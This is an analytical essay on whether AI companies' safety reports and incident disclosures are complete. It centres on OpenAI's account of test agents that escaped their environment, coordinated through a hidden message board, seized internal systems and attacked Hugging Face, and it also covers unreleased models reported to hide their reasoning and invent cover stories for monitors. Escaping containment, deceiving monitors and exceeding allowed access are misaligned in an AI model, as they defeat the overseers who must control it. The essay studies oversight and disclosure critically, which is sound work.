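People who work at AI companies can see what outsiders can't, so their accounts might show whether the published reports are complete. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026 he resigned after three and a half years at the company and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken.

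His main complaint was about haste. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. He said he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. He thought AI companies should be run like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was strengthening its security, working more with outside testers, and making sure that its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure".

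In the passages that reporters quoted, Robinson did not accuse OpenAI of leaving worrying results out of its safety reports. He was explaining why he no longer trusted the company's approach, so he had some reason to mention any omissions he knew of. But this is only weak evidence that the reports were complete, because former employees may have to keep such details confidential, and the person in charge of writing a report can include only the results that other teams pass on.

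He did make one remark that bears on the reports, calling the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". If a company's own experts think this about a measure, a card that gives a model's score on it without a caveat would leave readers too confident in the result. Deciding whether OpenAI's reports did this would require comparing each report's wording with what its authors thought of the measures at the time.

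The other important account is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Those models had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

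Compared with the missing reports, this is better evidence that companies have worrying findings they have not fully published. It isn't evidence that they left those findings out of a system card, because an unreleased model doesn't usually have one yet. The sources were unnamed, and the article gives no results from particular tests that a reader could compare with a published claim. People who agree to talk to a reporter about safety are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so two dozen worried sources can't show what most of the staff believe. Readers should allow for this selection as they would with a company's own report.

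The companies had also acknowledged the general problem publicly. In September, the head of Anthropic's research on alignment (making models do what people intend) wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Replying to Mills, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

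A general warning can mislead when the danger has already appeared, as Facebook's warning about misused data did. A developer that says only that future models may become hard to control, when its current ones already are, gives readers a similar false impression. Anthropic's statements were franker because they described a problem that was already developing.

Pusateri's assurance in October is harder to assess. A reader would take it to mean that OpenAI could control the models it already had. If the company's tests had already shown otherwise, he left out something readers needed to know. He did add that OpenAI would "pause training or hold back models" when it had to slow down, which at least suggested there might be problems. The people who spoke to Mills described the situation in November, and by her account recent breakthroughs had surprised even the researchers. To judge the October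 statement, we would need to know what the tests had shown by early that month and whether the people who approved it had seen the results.

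## Can a company hold back details without misleading?

AI companies often have good reasons for not publishing everything they know. A working method for breaking into a network would help criminals, details of how a company trains its models would help its competitors, and the findings of a two-day-old inquiry may be wrong. But even when a company has a good reason to leave something out, it can mislead people if it doesn't say that it has done so.

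The usual solution is to say that details have been left out. The company with six evaluations could write that its model broke into a practice network, and that it is withholding the method because criminals could use it. This works because a reader who wants to judge the model mainly needs to know that the break-in happened, and disclosing that doesn't give criminals the method.

A company can admit that it has left something out and still mislead readers if the admission is too vague. Suppose the company publishes its four clean results and adds, "We are withholding two results for security reasons." On the figures used earlier, the chance that the model is dangerous is under 1% if both missing results are clean, about 6% if one is worrying and 37% if both are. The reader may suspect that the company would not need to hide clean results, but she can only guess. "We have omitted certain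 details" is even less helpful, since the details could be two alarming results or just server names.

A company can mislead readers even when it says exactly what it is withholding. Suppose it writes, "We are withholding the result of our cybersecurity evaluation. We believe the model is safe to release." Readers will reasonably assume that the missing result does not count heavily against that conclusion. A company therefore should not publish a conclusion that a withheld fact would overturn. It can reveal the gist of the fact, weaken the conclusion or leave the conclusion out.

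### What OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They were working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21 and added to its account over the next five weeks. The later disclosures included dates, so outsiders can compare what the company had said at each stage with what some of its staff already knew.

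| Date | What OpenAI had made public | What some of its staff already knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test | The agents shared a message board, had taken over an internal service by early July, and had since gained control of a research cluster |
| August 5 | All of the above | Staff had noticed the message board in late May and again on June 27 |
| August 26 | The warnings in May and June | Details of how OpenAI trained the main model, which it kept as trade secrets |

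In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and promised more when its investigation was complete. It disclosed plenty of bad news, including that the models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws. But it did not mention the message board where agents that were supposed to work separately had been sharing information. OpenAI later reported that its responders had spent the early hours of July 20 disabling 311 file repositories that the agents used for this purpose.

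The statement also left out an earlier incident. On July 5, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation had gained administrator control of the same internal service that the later attack went through. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs it thought were sufficient and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

Calling the findings preliminary warns readers that the company may learn more, but not that it has left out something important it already knows. The label therefore excuses OpenAI's statement that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says its writer believed this until outside investigators reported that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to find out how the test would be scored. There is no evidence that OpenAI knew this on July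 21. The label does not excuse leaving out the July 5 incident, because OpenAI's responders knew about it.

That incident mattered because OpenAI's statement also described its test environment as "highly isolated" and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Readers would have taken this to mean that good protections had failed once, unexpectedly, and that the company's monitoring had then worked. They would have been less impressed if they had known about the earlier takeover. They might also have wanted to know that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

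OpenAI could have completed this part of the account with one sentence, such as "Agents in an earlier test had taken over the same service, and we wrongly believed we had fixed the problem." That would hardly have helped attackers. The company's best excuse is haste. It published the statement only a day after linking its agents to the attack, and whoever wrote it may not have known what the responders had found on July 5.

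The excuse is weaker for an update OpenAI added a week later. The company wrote that it had not identified any other activity in its review "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. But its responders had known for eight days that agents had also gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers inside OpenAI. The company may have been thinking only of harm to outsiders, the subject of the update's next item. Severity is also a matter of judgment, but readers could not judge it for themselves without knowing about the cluster.

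Fortune (2026) reported that on July 23 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for the details of the hack to be released to the industry, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. An unfinished investigation is a good reason not to answer a question only when the company doesn't yet know the answer.

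#### The August 5 talk

Two OpenAI employees filled many of these gaps on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They revealed the message board, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and a similar internal incident that happened shortly before the main one, according to SC Media (2026). They also traced the agents' activity back to May and showed the audience some of the agents' written reasoning.

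Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) described an outage in early July that prompted an investigation, after which OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Its readers would probably conclude that the outage was the company's first warning, but an internal team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether the two speakers had heard about either warning.

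#### The August 26 report and its summary

OpenAI disclosed both warnings in a 37-page technical report on August 26, but the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes only the first. According to the summary, a team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That may well be accurate, but people who read only the summary could think the warning never got beyond one team, when responders had seen the message board themselves in June and let the evaluation continue. The omission is less serious than the earlier ones because the summary links to the full report. OpenAI is also franker in the summary in one respect, admitting that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while in the report it says only that they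 "could have".

OpenAI also said in the report that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Leaving out the details is reasonable here, because readers know they have not yet had a full explanation of why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report left out the prompt (the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents) and did not disclose the omission. The prompt could have been very important, because if the researchers had told the agents to succeed by any means, readers would blame the researchers more and worry less about the model. The outside investigators found that the instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task and warned agents that any other approach would fail. The missing prompt therefore probably does not change the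 conclusion, but people who had only OpenAI's report could not have known that.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

The investigators were two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's findings, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

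OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They therefore did not examine the activity in May or the takeover of the research cluster on July 19. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for a study of that attack, but not of everything the agents did.

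The two sides also agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators did not consider whether similar incidents had happened before, how the behavior arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Someone who saw the two reports come out together might easily have assumed that each confirmed the other.

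OpenAI agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of the inquiry. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.

The inquiry improved because the investigators recorded what was missing from their evidence. OpenAI had originally planned for them to visit for two days. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. It had chosen these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

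They then tested the new collection by picking 100 random messages and looking for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Readers of a company's safety report can rarely learn this much about how the company chose its evidence.

### How METR's redaction statement works

The report begins with what METR calls a redaction summary statement, according to which OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" except where the report notes otherwise.

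1. OpenAI asks to remove something that is not public.
2. The investigators and OpenAI try to agree on wording that tells readers what kind of thing is missing.
3. If they agree, that wording goes into the report where the gap is.
4. If they can't agree and the investigators think the missing information is important, the statement at the top has to reveal that there is an important gap.

To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the main model, according to a note in the text. For the same reason, it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so that readers could tell them apart from the quotations.

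The statement is useful because it comes from people who have seen what OpenAI removed. If OpenAI itself had promised that nothing important was missing, readers would have had only its word. The statement is also more useful because METR uses it regularly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a nearly identical sentence covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a later report omitted the sentence, regular readers would suspect that something important was missing.

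Outside reviewers can also assess a company's reasons for its redactions. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it saw evidence that the public did not. It concluded that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. The statement in the Hugging Face report is narrower because it covers whether the missing information matters, not whether OpenAI was right to remove it.

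The statement covers what OpenAI removed from the report, but not what the investigators never saw. It also covers only information that was important to their conclusions, which answer seven questions about a short period. OpenAI could know something alarming about what happened on July 19 without making the statement false. Readers would be wrong to take it as an assurance that OpenAI had revealed everything important about the incident. METR can't fairly be blamed for that mistake, because its report explains the limits in detail. OpenAI's summary, however, refers readers to an independent investigation without mentioning the dates it covered.

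### Were the terms too narrow?

The most serious complaint is about the days after July 13. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that the public evidence does not rule out the possibility that agents kept running secretly inside OpenAI or copied themselves elsewhere. Patel doubts that either happened. OpenAI has reported a good deal about its response, including that it rebuilt the compromised cluster, that the incident did not affect customer data, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But OpenAI hired those advisers, and the investigators who published their own report were not allowed to examine this period. The announced gap therefore covers facts that could change how serious a reader thinks the incident was.

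A second complaint comes from Arnold and Llerena, two critics quoted in Common Dreams, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body, like the one that investigates plane crashes, that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Other critics say an inquiry isn't independent if the company under investigation can delete parts of the report.

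METR defends the arrangement mainly by pointing to what it obtained. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use to analyze the records. METR thinks the inquiry sets an excellent precedent. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from allowing such inquiries.

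According to The Decoder, METR had recently urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what drove the behavior and how it arose from training. The OpenAI inquiry excluded the question of how the behavior arose from training.

Both sides seem largely right. The narrow terms did not make METR's report a half-truth, because the report describes them clearly. Without those terms, there would probably have been no published outside inquiry in the summer of 2026, since, as Platformer notes, the law did not require OpenAI to make this level of detail public. But an inquiry can support only conclusions about what it examined. OpenAI can fairly cite METR's work as evidence of how its agents behaved in the week of the attack, but not as evidence that the whole incident was under control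 by July 20.

### The October dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

OpenAI said the dismissed safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies, but it gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

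Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department did not complete her request to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

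Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI's explanation openly leaves out details, and it is vague, because "mishandled sensitive information" could describe anything from selling secrets to sending a file through the wrong channel. Employers have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, including the privacy of other people involved. But when the dismissed employees have published their own accounts, the employees' privacy is no longer much of a reason, and the company could at least say whether it objected to what Korbak told METR or only to how he told them.

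METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request records and rely on staff to explain how those records had been put together. If employees now think that talking too freely to an auditor could get them fired, the next auditor may learn less. A redaction statement would not reveal this, because facts the auditor never heard cannot be redacted.

### California's rule on redactions

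SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires developers to disclose when they omit information from certain documents. In documents published to meet the law's transparency requirements, such as the report it must issue with a new model, a developer may redact information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

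The company with six evaluations could meet this requirement by publishing all its results and adding, "We have removed the method our model used to break into the practice network, because publishing it would endanger the public." The note about the main model's training that METR and OpenAI agreed on would probably also qualify, since it identifies the kind of information withheld and the reason. But SB 53 did not govern that note, because the rule does not cover incident reports that a company publishes voluntarily or that outside investigators write.

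A developer has to describe what it redacts, but only in as much detail as the reason for the redaction allows. Sometimes even a general description would give the secret away. If a company announced that it had removed a method for attacking one particular brand of router, criminals would know where to look. But this limit also gives a cautious lawyer an excuse for being vague, and outsiders who can't see the missing passage will struggle to tell whether the vagueness is justified. Keeping the full version helps, because someone with access could check the description against it in a later dispute.

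The rule has two other weaknesses. First, it does not require a developer to say whether the missing information would change a reader's conclusion. A report could disclose four clean results in full, redact two worrying ones and describe them only as "cybersecurity and behavioral results, removed for public safety". The developer would have described the character of the redaction and given a reason for it, though it might still violate the law's separate ban on misleading statements. Second, the rule applies only to information redacted from a document, so a developer that leaves a result out of the first draft has no redaction to describe.

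Legislators could partly correct the first weakness by borrowing from METR and requiring developers to state whether anything they redacted would significantly change the report's conclusions. This would not reveal the redacted material, but a developer that hid a decisive result would have to either admit that it was decisive or make a false statement.

### Secret findings about cryptography

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the two companies acknowledged that they had findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had also told the American government about the weaknesses they found.

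In this case a company can't easily give readers the details they need without also helping attackers. The people who run a bank's computers would like to know which of their systems are weak, but so would anyone planning to attack the bank. A fairly vague description is therefore reasonable. Readers still learn from it that the danger has grown, which they wouldn't if the company said nothing.

Withholding the details is a problem because the companies also say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. That conclusion depends entirely on the withheld facts, so outsiders can't check it. If it is wrong, a bank that waits two years to replace its encryption could be making a serious mistake.

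Readers have some evidence beyond the companies' word. American officials urged a faster switch to new methods because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*). Their advice is more useful than the reassurance alone, because people can act on it without attackers learning where to look. But officials are not entirely neutral, since American intelligence agencies also benefit from being able to break codes.

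The reason for secrecy will also weaken with time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, and warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Once other people can find the same weaknesses, secrecy mainly keeps the information from those who need to protect themselves. A company that withholds a finding to give others time to repair their systems should therefore say when it expects to publish, or at least what has to happen first.

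## Does a duty to complete the account make companies say less?

A law that punishes only misleading statements can discourage companies from disclosing what they know. Suppose two AI companies run the same six evaluations and get the same results, two of them worrying. One publishes a forty-page system card that explains five results well and the sixth badly, and the other publishes nothing. Only the first company risks liability, because lawyers can search its card for something it should have added. Its own lawyers will respond by making next year's card shorter. If enough companies do the same, the public will know less about AI risk, even though the rule was meant to give it a truer picture.

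Soon after California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a commenter in an online discussion argued that its ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is probably safest. The commenter thought the problem would be worse for views that went against prevailing opinion. Someone else replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and that punishing bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm if the law also makes companies publish fairly detailed reports. The first commenter answered that companies can still avoid the subject outside those reports, since nothing requires them to give interviews or write blog posts.

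Fear of discouraging openness can also affect the people who examine AI companies, as METR admitted of its report on the Hugging Face attack. That fear came from the chance that companies would keep investigators out next time, not from any law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside reviews of AI developers, describes a similar trade-off. Developers may be more willing to host a review if nobody publishes anything about it, but then outsiders can't judge its quality, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems.

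### Why silence may not be safe

The objection rests on the assumption that a company can stay silent without consequences. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a reason to doubt this. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gave the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A wary customer will wonder about the charts he didn't bring. If customers are wary enough, they will assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, so he has to tell them anything good he can.

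Suppose every AI developer has a safety score from 1 to 10, all scores are equally common, and any developer can prove its score for free. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 5.5, every developer with a 6 or higher publishes. Readers then realize that the silent developers have scores of 1 to 5, which average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 publish too. The average among the rest falls to 2, so developers with a 3 publish, followed by those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can infer that any developer still silent has a 1.

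Farina and colleagues call this the unraveling principle. If it held for AI companies, they could never be purely silent in the sense used here, because saying nothing would always convey bad news. But the principle holds only under several conditions.

- The company can prove its results and cannot fake them.
- Publishing them costs it nothing.
- Readers know that the company has the results.
- Readers draw the right conclusion when it keeps quiet.

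Frontier developers don't clearly meet any of these conditions. Outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's tests, so a published score is not proof. Publishing can help criminals or invite a lawsuit. Readers often don't know whether a company ran a particular evaluation, so they can't distinguish a company that never tested for a danger from one that tested and hid the result. The last condition depends on how people react to silence, which economists have studied in the laboratory.

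### Warnings that speed up rivals

Competition gives companies another reason not to publish. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, takes that remark as a sign that competitors may read a warning as evidence of a lab's progress, since only an advanced lab could have built such a model. He also notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough.

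In Ding's model, a lab that finds a verifiable danger can publish a warning or keep quiet. The warning helps defenders, for example by identifying software they need to repair, and it doesn't directly reveal how advanced the lab is. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and make its next research investment sooner. The labs with the most valuable leads lose the most when rivals do this, so they keep quiet more often.

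Paying labs to report dangers would produce more warnings, but it would also make rivals speed up more often. Within a certain range, doubling what a lab gains from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so this happens four times as often. Without payments, a lab whose only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt both companies will warn only if the repairs reduce the risk of an accident more than the faster race raises it. Payments can tempt it to warn even when doing so wouldn't make an accident less likely.

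The model is theoretical, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Still, it describes a reason for silence unrelated to legal liability. If Ding is right, repealing the duty to complete would not persuade the most advanced labs to talk.

### What a ban on half-truths does to disclosure

Dye and Beyer (2022) studied the objection more directly in *On the disclosure of half-truths and the duty to update*. They modeled a manager who has two pieces of news about his firm and wants investors to value it as highly as possible. He can disclose both pieces, one or neither when half-truths are legal, but only both or neither when they are illegal.

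Managers in the model disclose a wider range of information overall when half-truths are banned, even though a ban might seem certain to push some of them into silence. According to Kinni (2023), in *When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News*, the ban gives managers a new reason to speak. When half-truths are legal, investors discount every announcement in case the manager is holding back something worse. Under an enforced ban, they can take an announcement as the whole story, so the manager gets more credit for it and will publish news that was not quite good enough before. *On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* reports that investors also grow more suspicious of silent managers under a ban.

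Dye and Beyer found the same when they compared a broad definition of half-truths with a narrow one. Judges who define half-truths narrowly, so that companies will not be afraid to speak, may therefore reduce disclosure.

An example with two firms shows how a ban can have opposite effects. Each firm has two results, and its true value is their sum. Readers value a silent firm at 8. If a firm publishes only one result, they assume the other is worth 3.

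| What the firm publishes | Value readers give a firm with results 9 and 2 | Value readers give a firm with results 7 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better result | 12 | 10 |
| Both results | 11 | 7 |
| Nothing | 8 | 8 |

Both firms do best by publishing a half-truth. If the law forbids half-truths, the firm with 9 and 2 publishes everything, because full disclosure gives it 11 and silence gives it 8. The firm with 7 and 0 goes silent, because silence gives it 8 and full disclosure gives it only 7.

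The objection is right that the weaker firm says less under the ban, but its readers end up closer to the truth. The half-truth led them to value the firm at 10, which is 3 too high, while silence leaves their estimate only 1 too high. Critics of the duty tend to count how much companies say, but the purpose of a safety report is to help people judge the risk accurately. The ban won't always make readers' judgments more accurate, as the earlier example with a single worrying result showed.

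These figures are invented and are not the equilibrium of Dye and Beyer's model, in which investors' guesses have to match what managers do. If these were the only two firms, readers would eventually notice that hidden results were worth 1 on average, not 3. Under the ban, they would also learn that a silent firm is worth 7.

The model leaves out an option that the duty to complete allows. The weaker firm could publish its 7 and say that it is withholding a second result. The firm would do better this way than by saying nothing, as long as readers assumed the missing result was worth more than 1. So even a company with a good reason for secrecy does not have to stay silent.

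#### Would a duty to update discourage the first report?

A company might also hesitate to publish if it knew it would have to correct the record later. Kinni gives the example of Elon Musk, who tweeted in 2018 that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the money. He probably acquired a duty to update when he dropped the plan. Dye and Beyer found that such a duty leads managers to disclose more over time without reducing what they disclose at first.

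Suppose a company that has published a good safety result is worth 10, but there is an even chance that later tests will cut this to 6. If the company must report bad news, investors will end up valuing it at 10 or 6, an average of 8. If it has no such duty and says nothing more whatever the tests find, investors who know the odds will value it at 8. The company does equally well on average either way, so in this simple example the duty gives it no reason to hold back the first result.

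This works only if investors are as careful as the model assumes. If they kept valuing a quiet company at 10, the duty would cost it 2 on average, and it might decide not to publish. Beyer told Kinni that investors may not be fully rational even on average, and she is reluctant to base policy recommendations on the model.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling principle with a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another or withhold it. Players revealed good information and withheld bad, whereas under the principle nearly everyone would have revealed what they knew. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many of the players who could be shown the information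 were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and readers of safety reports seldom get any feedback.

The urn experiment by Farina and colleagues included sessions in which senders could show every ball they had drawn. The theory predicts that senders will show at least 78% of their balls when they draw one and 73% when they draw three. They showed 66% and 63%. Receivers who saw no balls put the chance of a red urn about 10 percentage points too high in the one-ball sessions and 15 points too high in the three-ball sessions, although the second figure is based on only 39 guesses. When senders showed everything, receivers' guesses were about 5 points too high with one ball and roughly right with three. Farina and colleagues also cite field studies which found that sellers withheld more information about the nutritional content of food and the hygiene grades of restaurants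 than the theory predicts.

So silence benefits companies more than the theory predicts, and a ban on half-truths may push more of them into it than Dye and Beyer's model implies. In the two-firm example, if readers valued a silent firm at 12 instead of 8, even the firm with 9 and 2 would stop publishing. But half-truths fooled people about as badly as silence did in the urn experiment, so readers' credulity is not a reason to permit them.

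### What companies did when the law changed

If the threat of lawsuits makes companies say less, they should say more when lawsuits become harder to bring. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit made them harder to bring in the nine western states it covers. It ruled that shareholders suing over misstatements or omissions had to point to facts strongly suggesting that the company had been "deliberately reckless", while courts elsewhere required only ordinary recklessness. Joel Houston and three colleagues tested the prediction by comparing 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), class actions fell 50% more in the western states than in the rest of the country.

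The western companies then said less. Before the ruling, the two groups published earnings forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. The change reversed after 2007, when the Supreme Court set a more uniform national standard. Houston and his colleagues think companies often publish forecasts to avoid lawsuits, because shareholders also sue companies for disclosing too little. These findings are good evidence against the objection, but they may be weaker evidence now, because the *Macquarie* ruling gave companies less to fear from saying nothing.

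Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found the opposite for another kind of lawsuit, the derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. When states passed laws making these suits harder to file, companies issued more forecasts and voluntary announcements and wrote longer discussions of their business. But Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative suits between 1996 and 2015, and found no evidence that they changed voluntary disclosure. If the laws didn't reduce these suits, something else may explain the extra announcements.

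*Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (2023) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Class actions under Rule 10b-5 are about disclosure itself, whereas derivative suits can be about any kind of corporate wrongdoing, so there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect. The number of announcements is also evidently a poor guide to how well informed people are. The study measured the gap in knowledge between people in the market, and found that it widened after the state laws even though companies disclosed more often. After a court case that made class actions less of a threat, companies disclosed less often, but the gap did not change significantly.

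Liability may also affect how companies describe themselves. In *Morrison* (2010), the Supreme Court stopped people who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in American courts. Lijun Lei, Sydney Qing Shu and Wayne Thomas studied how this affected companies' reports on their environmental and social conduct, which, like safety reports, are subject to mostly loose rules. The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* says that the reports became more optimistic in tone. The effect was stronger for foreign companies whose home countries cared less about these issues, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (2024), presumably because fewer people at home were checking.

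#### Canada's rule on environmental claims

The best field evidence for the objection comes from Canada. In June 2024 Parliament passed a law against greenwashing, or making false or unsupported claims about a company's effect on the environment. Just before it took effect, the Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's six largest oil sands companies, removed everything from its website except a notice in which it blamed the new law, as CTV News' *Pathways Alliance oilsands group removes all website, social media content* reported. Conor Chell, a lawyer at KPMG Law, said that the "vast majority" of companies had removed or significantly revised their environmental disclosures, according to National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*.

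Some of this silence may have had other causes. The Royal Bank of Canada blamed the law when it dropped a commitment to support $500 billion in sustainable finance. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called that explanation a cover and suspected the bank had found the work less profitable than it hoped. Julien Beaulieu, a lawyer who studies corporate climate responsibility, was not too worried by the silence because he expected the remaining claims to be more precise and better verified. Chell said companies were still working on sustainability but talking about it less.

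The Canadian law also went much further than banning half-truths. Pecman (2025) objects in *Greenwashing Provision Has No Place in New Competition Act* that the law made companies prove their environmental claims by an "internationally recognized methodology" without specifying one. Under such a rule, even a company whose claims are true and complete has a reason to delete them, because it can't be sure it has the right kind of proof. A similar law for AI would be especially risky, since experts have not agreed on how to show that a model is safe. SB 53 does not go this far, since it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

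### Making companies report

Legislators can respond to the objection by requiring companies to disclose. If both firms in the example had to publish both results, readers would value the firms correctly, at 11 and 7. SB 53 does something like this by requiring large developers to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. A developer that has to publish a report gains much less from keeping quiet.

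Mandatory reporting can achieve little. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that forced senders with a single ball to show it. The correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's real color stayed at 0.32 if receivers reacted as before, and rose to only 0.34 if they interpreted the ball correctly on average. One reason is that the rule also forced honest senders to show good balls they had been holding back to avoid misleading people. A developer may likewise have clean results from an evaluation it no longer trusts. If it has to publish them, it should be free to say why it doubts them, which the senders in the experiment couldn't do.

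When a company has many results, the law also has to specify which ones to report. Farina and colleagues consider requiring specific items, more items, or a standard summary like a nutrition label. They warn that each could backfire. A summary discards information, for instance, and a longer report may be more than readers can take in.

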